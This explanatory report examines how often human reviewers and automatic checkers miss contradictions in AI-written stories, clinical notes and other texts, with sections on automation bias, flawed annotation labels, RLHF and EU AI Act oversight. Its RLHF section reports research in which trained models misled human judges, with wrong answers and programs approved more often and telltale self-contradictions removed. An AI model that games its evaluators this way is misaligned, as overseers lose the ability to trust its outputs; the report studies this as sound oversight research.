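The writers were best at catching contradictions about characters, such as a shy girl who suddenly boasts to the whole class. They were worst at catching contradictions in factual details, the type closest to the errors in the trial report, and found only about one in 15. We would expect this if readers form a clear idea of a character but remember passing details only roughly.

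The paper seems to contradict itself about the writers' recall. Its text reports that they found 171 errors, or 17.1%, while its table gives an average of 138.5, or 13.9%. Both figures could be right if one writer found 171 and the other 106. The text also gives a wider range of recall across error types than the table's averages do, which suggests that the text describes the writers individually. Based on the table's average, the two writers found at most 277 different errors between them, about half as many as the program.

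The writers probably didn't read the stories closely. They earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, which allows less than five minutes per story if they worked eight-hour days. The same model's stories for the main benchmark averaged 5,424 words. If the test stories were about as long, reading all 200 at an ordinary 240 words a minute would take about 75 hours, more than the 48 hours in two days. The test may therefore be a fair guide to what badly paid people catch when they skim, but it is a poor guide to what careful readers could catch.

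The comparison also favours the program because it searches each story separately for each type of error, while the writers had to look for everything in one reading. A person could use a checklist to search the same way as the program.

The count of 1,000 is also less certain than it looks. If Qwen sometimes failed to plant an error as instructed, the measured recall is too low for both the writers and the program. If it also contradicted itself by accident, correctly flagging that contradiction lowered the measured precision. As in the main benchmark, some of the error types are not contradictions.

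Contradictions that a model inserts deliberately may be easier to notice than ones it makes by accident. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into scientific papers, then asked people to rate how naturally 50 of the contradictions read. They judged that 34% did not flow from the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. If the contradictions inserted into the stories stood out in similar ways, the writers would have found even fewer natural ones.

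### Short reports and expert readers

People do much better with short texts on a subject they know well. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, Gertz and colleagues planted errors in 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, less senior radiologists and trainees caught 80.0%, and GPT-4 caught 82.7%. The fastest human reader took 25 seconds per report, so reading quickly doesn't necessarily make a reviewer fail.

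But these figures do not measure how well radiologists detect contradictions, because the planted errors included omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. A spelling mistake is usually neither a contradiction nor an external error. A confusion of sides is a contradiction if the report describes a cyst in the left kidney and then recommends a scan of the right one. If the report names the wrong kidney throughout, the error is external, and a reviewer can find it only by checking the image.

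Reviewers who know the subject seem to catch more contradictions. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* found that the model DeepSeek-R1 detected between 83% and 94% of errors in three sets of reports. Radiologists did about as well, but doctors from other specialties and non-doctors did worse. A radiologist knows which findings belong together, so they may recall an earlier statement that a layperson wouldn't connect with the later one.

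Even reviewers who compare a text with its source miss errors. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), researchers started with summaries in which people had marked 1,627 conflicts with the source. They asked a language model to list as many further conflicts as it could, and human annotators removed the false alarms. This raised the total to 2,131, including conflicts in 128 summaries that had seemed consistent. The first annotators had found at most 76% of the errors.

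Some of the difference may come from the model's stricter standards. It flagged, for example, a summary that said the astronaut Chris Hadfield "left" the International Space Station, because the source said only that it was time for him to leave. All of these are external errors, which the annotators could check against the source. A person looking for a contradiction also has everything they need in front of them, but doesn't know which two sentences to compare.

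### Believing that a machine wrote the text

The results so far don't settle whether people read a text less carefully when they think a machine wrote it. Flores Cruz (2026), in *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text*, tested this with AI-generated explanatory passages that contained either contradictions or statements that conflicted with outside knowledge. Some readers believed a person had written the passage, some believed an AI had, and others had no information about the author.

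Readers' beliefs about the author had no significant effect on how many inconsistencies they caught, their sensitivity or their response bias. In an exploratory analysis, readers with better comprehension and working memory caught more. This fits the earlier distinction between passive and deliberate checking. Working memory had no effect on validation in van Moort and colleagues' reading experiments, whereas Flores Cruz's readers had to identify the problem.

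Labels can still change how much people like a text. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), people had little preference between AI and human writing without labels, but with labels they preferred whatever was marked "Human Generated", even when the researchers had swapped the labels. A reader may therefore think less of a report because an AI wrote it, without being any better at finding its contradictions.

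### Slower text and more flags

In a second experiment, Flores Cruz presented the words at 100, 300 or 600 words a minute. Readers at 100 words a minute caught significantly more inconsistencies than those at 600, but they were also more willing to call a passage inconsistent. Sensitivity, the ability to tell inconsistent passages from consistent ones, did not differ significantly.

Flores Cruz interprets this as evidence that slower presentation "enhanced inconsistency detection". That is true if detection means the number of inconsistencies caught, but people can catch more just by flagging more, which is how Ben caught more than Anna in the earlier example.

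The extra flags may still be worthwhile because they catch more contradictions, provided someone can settle a false alarm in seconds by looking up a figure. But a manager could get the same benefit by telling people to flag anything doubtful, without making them read slowly. Reading a 9,000-word report at 100 words a minute takes an hour and a half.

Speed may still affect sensitivity. Six hundred words a minute is more than twice an ordinary reading speed, and people probably understand a text less well at that pace. A modest difference in d′ is hard to detect when each person sees only one speed, because people differ so much. The words also appeared at a set speed, which is closer to watching a chatbot produce an answer than to reading a document at one's own pace. Slowing down to look back at an earlier figure might help much more than waiting longer for the next word.

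### A wrong mark beside the right answers

Many reviewers also have to decide whether to overrule a machine's judgement. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, studied this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list marking each answer right or wrong, and a score of 5 out of 10.

Some teachers saw a list with four right answers, which deserved 8 out of 10, so the mark was too harsh. Others saw a list with one right answer, which deserved 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers also told teachers, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then marked the exercise themselves.

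If each answer is worth two points, the mark contradicts the list beside it. This contradiction should be among the easiest to find, since a teacher only has to count the right answers and double the number. The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' marks were from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was 3 points away.

| The mark of 5 was | Teachers told it came from a colleague | Teachers told it came from an AI |
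|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. Their average correction was 0.20 points smaller, or about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' age, subject, county and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50.

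The AI label had no reliable effect on how teachers corrected the lenient mark. The interval for that effect runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so this result alone cannot rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But in an analysis of all the teachers together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

The remaining error matters more than the label. Under both labels, between 46% and 64% of the original 3-point error survived the teachers' review, depending on the group. Some of that may have been deliberate, since teachers mentioned learning difficulties, illness and home life in their final comments as reasons to adjust a grade. The study lacked a comparison group without suggested marks, which would have shown how far teachers stray from the fair mark on their own.

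The experiment also cannot distinguish teachers who failed to notice the conflict from those who noticed it and deferred to the mark. Goulas and colleagues say that the AI label affected harsh marks mostly by raising the grader's perceived ability. This contradicts their earlier report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both the harsh and the lenient case. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so some may have been justifying their choice.

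### When automation bias adds to misreading

In principle, researchers can separate automation bias from ordinary misreading by giving two groups the same faulty text and telling one group that a person wrote it and the other that a machine did. The errors the first group misses are ordinary oversights, and any extra misses in the second group are due to the label. By this test, Flores Cruz found no sign of automation bias, and the Greek teachers showed some, but only for harsh marks.

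The tasks may explain the difference. Flores Cruz's readers had to look for inconsistencies with no opinion from the supposed author about whether there were any. The teachers were given a verdict and had to decide whether to replace it. Deferring to a machine is easier when it has already answered the question.

Trust also depends on how well the machine has performed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

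These drops are measured against the radiologists' performance with correct suggestions, so they overstate the harm compared with having no suggestion. No radiologist received the same wrong advice labeled as a colleague's, so some of the effect may be deference to advice in general. The wrong suggestions also conflicted with the image. A contradiction within a text may affect reviewers differently, because even a reader who trusts the system completely has two statements to choose between.

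Well-written text could worsen automation bias by sounding more certain than it should. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. Glenberg's students and Frick and Schüler's participants missed many contradictions in texts they didn't believe a machine had written, so fluency can mislead readers even without automation bias.

Trust in a machine may do more harm by persuading people to skip parts of a text than by affecting how they read it. Experiments like Flores Cruz's can't show this, because their participants have to read the whole passage. In a survey of healthcare workers who use AI to draft clinical documents, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* found an average verification rate of 70%, which implies that nearly a third of the drafted content was not reviewed line by line. People who trusted the tools more checked less, while those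 who had already seen errors checked more. Some respondents may have sensibly concentrated on the riskiest passages, but the survey could not distinguish them from people who were complacent.

Incomplete checking misses a larger share of contradictions than of external errors. Suppose a clinician checks a random 70% of the statements in a draft and recognises every error those statements reveal. The clinician will find 70% of the external errors but only 49% (0.7 × 0.7) of the contradictions between two statements, because finding one requires checking both. If a total doesn't match the sum of its three parts, the clinician must check all four numbers, which happens 24% of the time. This is only an illustration, since real clinicians don't choose passages at random and miss some errors in what they read. But it suggests that checking the important sentences carefully, which may work well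 for wrong doses, could leave many contradictions undiscovered.

### Clinicians and AI drafts

Hospitals now use AI to draft visit notes, summaries and replies to patients, and clinicians are supposed to correct the drafts before anyone relies on them. Most studies of this review count the errors clinicians noticed or measure how much text they changed, so they do not show how many errors clinicians missed.

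In a 2024 pilot, 31 doctors used an *AI scribe*, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. They rated 356 of the 7,545 notes for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. According to *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, they reported omissions in 18% of the notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. Doctors edited a median of 9% of the text. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, which describes the survey, lists no separate category for contradictions. If a note recorded that a patient had stopped taking a drug but also included an instruction to continue it, a doctor could have reported the contradiction as a hallucination or not reported it at all.

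Omissions and hallucinations are mostly external errors, because they show up when someone compares the note with the consultation. The same is true of the mistakes in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, where clinicians checked summaries against simulated patient records and reported 11 inaccuracies in the AI-written ones. One summary said that a doctor had raised a patient's diabetes medication because the disease was getting worse. A reader could find this mistake only by checking the full record, which showed that the patient had tolerated the lower dose and that the relevant blood test had not yet taken place.

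Human review can remove many errors. *For the record* reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often fails by mishearing a word, which can leave a sentence that makes no sense, so these errors may be easier to spot than a contradiction between two sensible sentences. The paper also notes that omissions are particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing. A contradiction may be just as hard to spot if the reader never compares the two statements, even though both are on the page.

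Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients have a similar gap. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 of them, published from 2023 to 2025. In hospital trials, clinicians had to edit nearly every draft before sending it, and researchers commonly measured how much the text changed and how long it was. A heavily edited reply can still contradict itself, so these measures don't show whether clinicians caught the contradictions. Editing can even create a contradiction, as when a clinician corrects an appointment date in the first paragraph but misses it in the last.

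Official guidance gives clinicians little specific help with contradictions. *Regulating the drafting fiction* found that documents on AI scribes agree that clinicians must verify the note but differ on which errors they should look for. An Australian safety body gives some of the clearest examples of these errors, including invented diagnoses, which are external errors.

Under the protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the treating doctor will complete an error form for each AI-written discharge document. Contradictions are one of the form's seven categories of error. That category covers disagreements between sections of the document but also some discrepancies with outside information, so the results may not separate the two. The doctors can also record only the contradictions they notice. To find out how many they miss,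 the researchers would have to plant some or have other people search the same documents.

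## What do missed contradictions do to evaluation and oversight?

Reviewers who score a model's output by reading it can count only the contradictions they notice, so the score depends on both how many contradictions the model makes and what share of them the reviewers catch. If reviewers catch a smaller share of one model's contradictions than of another's, they can rank the worse model first.

### How the worse model can rank first

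Suppose model A makes 0.40 contradictions per report and reviewers catch 25% of them. Model B makes 0.50, but its prose is smoother and reviewers catch only 15%.

| Model | Contradictions per report | Share caught | Contradictions recorded per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 25% | 0.10 |
| B | 0.50 | 15% | 0.075 |

In a made-up example, model B makes 25% more contradictions than model A, but reviewers catch only 15% of B's contradictions and 25% of A's. B's recorded contradiction count is therefore 25% lower than A's, so B looks more consistent. With these error rates, B scores better than A whenever reviewers catch less than 20% of its contradictions, which is four fifths of A's catch rate.

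If reviewers caught 25% of the contradictions from both models, the ranking would be right, but the gap would shrink from 0.10 to 0.025. Reviewers would need about 1,400 reports from each model, instead of about 350, for a gap of that size to be statistically significant. This assumes that contradictions occur independently and that reviewers raise no false alarms.

The least certain assumption is that smoother prose lowers the share of contradictions that reviewers catch. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested a similar effect, that of assertive wording. The researchers told language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the answers. They marked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed more false statements and more conflicts with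 the user's request when the wording was assertive, but assertiveness had no significant effect on how often they reported that an answer contradicted itself.

Assertive prose isn't quite the same as smooth prose, and the answers may have contained too few contradictions to show an effect. Still, this experiment does not support the guessed drop from 25% to 15%.

There is better evidence for other reasons why catch rates might differ. The two professional writers who searched stories for planted errors caught 24.2% of the errors about characters and 6.8% of the errors in factual details. If all of A's contradictions were about characters and all of B's were in factual details, reviewers with those catch rates would record 0.097 contradictions per report for A and 0.034 for B. Length could also affect catch rates. Glenberg's students caught 79% of the contradictions in one-paragraph texts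 and 51% in three-paragraph texts, a large enough drop to reverse the ranking if B wrote longer reports.

Length can also distort an automatic judge's scores, because a judge cannot list every contradiction in a very long story. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* avoids this by having the judge assess passages close to the length the benchmark was designed for, 8,000 to 10,000 words.

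### Tests against incomplete labels

Researchers often test a checking program against labels from human annotators. If the annotators missed a contradiction and the program finds it, the correct flag counts as a false alarm.

Suppose a set of reports contains 100 contradictions and annotators mark 50 of them. A program flags 90 passages, of which 80 are real contradictions, so its precision is 89%. If it is equally good at finding marked and unmarked contradictions, only 40 of its flags match a label, and its measured precision is 44%. Its measured recall is still correct, at 80%. But annotators probably mark the contradictions that are easiest to notice. If those are also the easiest for the program to find, its measured recall will be too high. A program that found only the 50 marked contradictions would get a perfect score despite missing the other 50.

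*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, the September 2025 study in which a language model helped people find more errors in summaries, suggests how much missed errors can distort an evaluation. The first annotators had found only 76% of the errors on the final list, so a checker that flagged exactly those on the final list would have had a measured precision of 76% against the original labels. It would also have seemed to raise false alarms in 128 of the 500 summaries that those annotators had labelled consistent.

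Two people who reviewed the model's suggestions for the same 150 examples agreed 88% of the time. The new labels may still favour models similar to the one that proposed the extra errors, because the labels omit errors that both that model and the people missed. All of these errors are conflicts with a source, so annotators could miss a quite different share of contradictions.

*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* reports a small test of the ConStory-Bench checker on 36 stories. Two readers had independently searched each story for 19 types of error, including contradictions. The checker reported eight errors, counting each type once per story, and only four matched the human labels. Its precision was 50%, compared with 88% in Li and colleagues' test with planted errors.

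The checker may be less precise on stories without planted errors, or the readers may have missed some real errors. The two readers marked 12 and 13 errors but agreed on only seven. A coordinator then settled their disagreements, so the final list should contain at least those seven errors, but it has only five. Perhaps the coordinator also rejected some errors that both readers had marked. If the researchers instead left them out by mistake, some of the checker's four "false alarms" could be errors that both readers had found.

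### Wrong labels

Annotators also mark errors that aren't there. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, hired crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test to mark errors in short texts, such as weather forecasts, generated from data. The researchers then judged 108 of these marks and found 49 (45.3%) correct. Another 17 pointed to a real problem but gave it the wrong category, and four were partly correct. The researchers judged 31 plainly wrong and could not decide about the other seven.

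About 65% of the marks identified some real problem, which is better than a reader would expect from the headline figure. But a program that correctly ignored one of the 31 passages marked by mistake would seem to have missed an error, so its measured recall would be too low.

The language models, with 49.5% of their marks correct, did about as well as the crowdworkers but often marked different passages. The models' correct marks overlapped with the human ones by only 24%, or 51% if the category did not have to match. A test that treated the human marks as the truth would have penalised the models for many of their correct marks.

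Screening annotators does not always solve the problem. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 crowdworkers to find errors in short hotel descriptions. They offered a bonus for passing two attention checks, one of which gave a hotel in Dubai a view across the Hudson River. Only 24% passed both. Many workers marked too many errors, and the researchers suspect they labelled a claim an error when they couldn't quickly find it in the source.

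### Correcting an automatic count

Other researchers now use the ConStory-Bench checker to score their own systems, as *ConWriter* does. If a checker's precision and recall are known, its count can be corrected:

true number ≈ flags × precision ÷ recall

In the test with planted errors, the checker's precision was 0.884 and its recall was 0.550. Dividing precision by recall gives the correction factor of about 1.6 mentioned earlier, which would raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate from 0.520 to about 0.84 errors per 10,000 words. This correction assumes that the checker has the same precision and recall on ordinary stories as on the test stories.

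This assumption is doubtful because precision usually falls when real errors are rare. The test stories had five planted errors each, and the checker raised 72 false alarms in 200 stories, or 0.36 per story. In the main benchmark, it flagged only 0.37 errors per Claude Sonnet 4.5 story. If false alarms were as common there, almost none of those flags would be right. False alarms were probably less common in the benchmark, since GPT-5's stories averaged only 0.09 flags in total. Some of the 72 may also have been real contradictions that nobody planted.

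The human labels in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* suggest a very different correction. With a precision of 50% and a recall of 80%, the checker would overcount errors, and its count would have to be multiplied by about 0.6. This estimate rests on only eight flags and on labels that may be wrong, but it is enough to leave unclear whether the published densities are too low or too high.

Multiplying every model's score by the same factor also leaves the ranking unchanged, but the checker finds some types of error better than others. In Li and colleagues' test, the correction factor was about 1.4 for factual details and 2.6 for narrative coherence. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and Ring-1T, have the same total error density of 0.435 across the five types. Correcting each type separately raises the total to 0.69 for Qwen3-32B and 0.62 for Ring-1T, because more of Qwen3-32B's errors were of the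 type the checker tends to miss.

In the benchmark's main table, the densities for the five types should also add up to each model's overall density, but they do not. The table gives overall densities of 0.537 for Qwen3-32B and 0.539 for Ring-1T. For GPT-4o, the types add up to 0.761, but the overall figure is 0.711. The researchers may have averaged the columns over different sets of stories.

### Training on human ratings

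Developers also use human ratings to train models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare outputs, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Developers then adjust the language model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. If raters overlook a certain kind of contradiction, training does little to discourage it.

Hosking and colleagues had one group of people rate the overall quality of answers and another group mark the errors in them. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, and false statements and conflicts with the request lowered it much less. In an experiment on wording, more assertive answers got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. The researchers warned that training on such ratings could make models more assertive, although they had only preliminary evidence that it did.

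Raters also had trouble judging contradictions separately from general quality. As an attention check, the study showed them some answers written for a different request. They reported more contradictions in these answers, even though whether an answer contradicts itself doesn't depend on the request. A bad overall impression may have caused this, and if so, people may also overlook contradictions in answers that make a good impression.

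*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how training affects people's ability to judge a model. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In another task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct.

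The researchers compared models before and after training. For the questions, the training signal was a prediction of either how people would judge such arguments or which chatbot answers people generally prefer. For the programs, it was whether the program passed the two simplest tests, because the students mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. After training, the models' answers and programs were hardly more accurate, but people approved them more often.

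| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People did not seem to be trying less hard. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward. When the researchers trained the models on whether the output was actually correct, wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the cause was probably the flawed training signal rather than training in general.

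Before training, the model often contradicted itself when arguing for a wrong answer. It might begin by defending answer A and end by defending B, which made the mistake easy to spot. Training made its arguments for wrong answers more consistent without making its answers more accurate, so reviewers lost a useful warning sign.

Training could also lower the catch rate without making the prose any smoother, if it removes only the contradictions that raters notice. Suppose a model makes 0.25 obvious contradictions and 0.25 subtle ones per report, and reviewers catch 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. If training cuts the obvious ones to 0.05 and leaves the subtle ones unchanged, the true total falls by 40%, from 0.50 to 0.30. The recorded number falls by 71%, from 0.225 to 0.065, so the recorded drop overstates the improvement. The share of contradictions that reviewers catch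 also falls, from 45% to 22%.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they used small or old models. The 2025 work described above adds evidence about the ratings, since it found many missing and mistaken labels even among annotators who had passed a qualifying test. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), people who checked a face-detection program over several rounds came to think it was less accurate, although its accuracy was constant. The perceived decline was greater among people who corrected the program's errors than among those who only marked its output right or wrong. None of these newer studies repeated Wen and colleagues' comparison using current models, so the effect could now be larger or smaller.

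### What Article 14 requires

Ratings and labels affect which models people build and choose. When a person has to approve a particular output, a missed contradiction can directly affect a patient or a loan applicant. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, a category that excludes many everyday uses of chatbots.

In the European Commission's text of Article 14, the main duty falls on the *provider*, the company that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build in oversight measures or specify measures for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. The measures should be proportionate to the risk and suit the context. They must enable overseers to detect anomalies, override the system and stay aware of automation bias, among other things, but the article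 doesn't mention contradictions.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. *Article 113* of the Act now gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure;
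- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery.

### Approval by reading alone

Suppose a bank uses AI to write credit assessments, and an employee reads each one before approving or rejecting it. Of 100 assessments, 40 contradict themselves, and the employee catches and rejects a quarter of those. Of the 90 approved, 30 still contradict themselves, so the review has lowered the share of faulty assessments only from 40% to 33%. These figures are invented, but professional writers caught less than a quarter of the contradictions in long stories. The employee might do better with short assessments on a familiar subject.

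The duty to help overseers stay aware of automation bias may do little about such contradictions. People miss many of them in texts they don't believe a machine wrote, and Flores Cruz found that telling readers an AI had written a passage made no significant difference. Awareness could help more when a system gives a verdict, as with the Greek teachers, or when trust leads people to skip parts of a text. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act on different grounds, arguing that a focus on providers does not adequately address how a system's design and context of use cause the bias. For example, a provider can warn the bank about automation bias, but the bank decides how much time the employee has for each assessment.

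Article 14 also requires effective oversight, including suitable "human-machine interface tools". Reading research suggests these tools matter, because people may fail to notice a contradiction and still answer correctly when asked about the same facts. If the interface shows only the finished text, the employee has to think of the right question.

For remote biometric identification, the article requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. If two reviewers of the credit assessments each caught 25% of the contradictions independently, together they would catch 44%. They would catch fewer if they tended to miss the same ones, which seems likely for contradictions that are hard to notice.

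Authorities will also need a way to check whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on how well oversight works in practice. An authority can use a checklist to confirm that the bank has a trained employee and a way to reject an assessment. To learn how many contradictions the employee misses, someone has to give them texts with known contradictions.

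### Harmless contradictions and other duties

Many contradictions do no harm. In one story from *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, a sketchbook's cover changes from green to blue, which few readers would mind. Schmidtová and colleagues had experts from a hotel search company assess 60 passages that crowdworkers had marked as errors. The experts found no error in 32 of them. Of the 28 real errors, 13 were unlikely to lead to complaints, 13 might lead to complaints but not claims for compensation, and two were likely to bring such claims or seriously damage the company's reputation. These were external errors in advertising copy, so the shares could be very different for contradictions in medical notes.

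Which model is better can also depend on how serious the contradictions are. Suppose model A makes 0.40 contradictions per report, half of them serious, and model B makes 0.50, a tenth of them serious. A then makes 0.20 serious contradictions per report and B makes 0.05, so most users should prefer B even though it makes more contradictions overall.

But low catch rates would be reassuring only if reviewers mostly missed harmless contradictions, and there is little reason to assume they do. The *BMJ* reviewers described earlier found at most a third of the major errors planted in each paper, although most of those errors were not contradictions. Reviewers also can't judge whether a contradiction matters until someone finds it.

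Many reviewers also have jobs other than checking for contradictions. Hosking and colleagues' raters could judge quality by whatever criteria they thought important. A journal reviewer has to decide whether a study is sound and worth publishing, and a doctor may concentrate on whether a letter describes the right treatment. They can do those jobs well and still miss a total that doesn't add up, so their ratings or approval shouldn't be used as evidence that the text is consistent if nobody asked them to check that.

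## Which checks catch more contradictions?

People and models both find more contradictions when given a narrower task than judging whether a text is consistent. The right task depends on which step in noticing a contradiction would otherwise fail. The invented trial report contains three contradictions, and no simple check is sure to find them all.

| Check | Sites add up to 500, not 480 | 312 of 480 is 65%, not 72% | Sites closed in March, Hull enrolled in May |
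|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a specific question | Yes, if someone thinks of it | Yes, if someone thinks of it | Yes, if someone thinks of it |
| Listing the statements about each site | Only if the reader also adds | No | Yes |
| Recalculating | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comparing claims two at a time | No | No | Yes, if the checker knows that Hull is one of the sites |

There is only weak evidence for aids that just encourage people to take more care, such as payment, warnings, hard-to-read fonts and slower text. In the experiments described earlier, these aids had small or mixed effects, or made people more likely to doubt correct text as well.

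### Working out what a statement implies

To answer a specific question, a reader has to work out an implication they might otherwise skip. Readers tested by Singer and colleagues overlooked almost half of the conflicts in a story but answered direct questions about the same facts well. They did so whether or not the statement fitted the story, so the questions don't seem to cause many false alarms. For the trial report, useful questions would be "How many patients did Leeds, York and Hull enrol together?" and "Did any site enrol patients after March?"

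Unlike Singer and colleagues, a reviewer doesn't know where the conflicts are. A reviewer could use a standard list of questions, asking what parts make up each total and whether anything happens after each closing date. The experiment doesn't show how well people would keep doing this when most of the questions reveal no contradiction.

Readers can check numbers with arithmetic instead of judgement. Adding 210, 165 and 125 takes a few seconds, and so does dividing 312 by 480. False alarms come mainly from rounding and from overlapping groups, for example if a patient moved from York to Hull and both sites counted them.

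Code can do the same sums for every number in a long report with very little computation, as statcheck does for p-values. But ordinary prose has no standard format, so a model usually has to extract the figures first, and the result depends on what it extracts. For example, the code will compare 480 with 500 only if the model has recorded that the three sites make up the whole trial.

### Bringing two statements together

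Listing all the claims about one person, place or quantity side by side spares the reader from having to recall the earlier one. A list for Hull would have three entries:

- Hull enrolled 125 patients.
- Hull closed to new patients in March.
- Hull enrolled 40 patients in May.

The conflict is now easy to see. But the report says only that "all sites" closed, so a reviewer who built the list by searching for "Hull" would leave out the second entry.

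The evidence for such lists is indirect. *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia et al., 2025) planted contradictions in fictitious legal documents, and people who read the documents detected the contradictions in only 43% of cases. When annotators judged pairs of passages that a program had already picked out, they agreed with each other 96% of the time on pairs from the same document. Annotators can agree and still be wrong, and the two tasks used different material, so comparing the figures doesn't show how much it helps to see the statements together. Still, *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern from preliminary studies, in which people were generally good at judging whether two statements conflicted but struggled to find the page with the conflicting one.

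Programs can do the finding. LegalWiz uses a cheap filter to choose pairs and a more expensive model to judge them:

1. For each sentence, the program looks for the five others closest to it in meaning and keeps those above a similarity threshold. It discards sentences of fewer than ten words, bare numbers and bullet points.
2. A small *natural language inference* (NLI) model, trained to classify how two sentences relate, labels each pair as contradiction, support or neither, and gives a confidence between 0 and 1.
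3. GPT-4o receives the pairs labelled as contradictions, plus any for which the small model's confidence was 0.7 or lower. It decides whether both statements can be true and gives its own confidence.
4. The program weights the two verdicts by confidence and flags the pair if the weighted score for "contradiction" is above 0.5.

Because only two models vote, the last step settles any disagreement in favor of the more confident one. If the small model outputs "contradiction" with a confidence of 0.6 and GPT-4o outputs "no contradiction" with 0.9, the score is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4, so the program does not flag the pair.

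Mantravadi and colleagues tested the method on 100 pairs from single documents, of which 38 were contradictions. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Method | Contradictions flagged (of 38) | Other pairs wrongly flagged (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| NLI model alone | 31 (82%) | 52 (84%) |
| GPT-4o alone | 29 (76%) | 10 (16%) |
| Combined | 34 (89%) | 4 (6%) |

The combination did better on both counts. It was weaker on pairs from different documents, where it flagged 39 of 51 contradictions and raised 20 false alarms. All these recall figures are probably too high, because the test included only pairs that one of the methods had flagged or that the researchers had planted. The test therefore left out any accidental contradiction that every method missed.

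The filter also limits what the judge can find. In the trial report, only the last sentence has ten or more words, so LegalWiz would discard the other four and have nothing to compare it with. Dropping the length rule would help catch the contradiction between March and May, but comparing two sentences in isolation would not reliably catch the wrong total, because the reader needs to know that the listed sites are the only ones.

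### What false alarms cost

A text with 200 claims has 19,900 pairs of claims, so a checker that wrongly flags 0.1% of them raises about 20 false alarms. If the text also contains five contradictory pairs and the checker catches 55% of them, a reviewer receives about 23 flags, of which about three are correct, so precision is 12%.

A reviewer who spends a minute on each flag finds about three contradictions in 23 minutes. That may be a good use of time for a drug trial, but not for a routine email. As a simple rule, a flag is worth checking if its chance of being right, multiplied by the harm of missing a real contradiction, outweighs the time needed to check it.

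Filtering reduces the number of comparisons. With at most five candidates for each claim, 200 claims give no more than 1,000 pairs, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce one false flag. But the rate is unlikely to stay that low, because the filter keeps the pairs that look most alike, and these are the easiest to mistake for contradictions. A rate of 1% would produce ten false flags. The filter also misses any contradiction between claims that don't seem similar in meaning.

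### A separate pass

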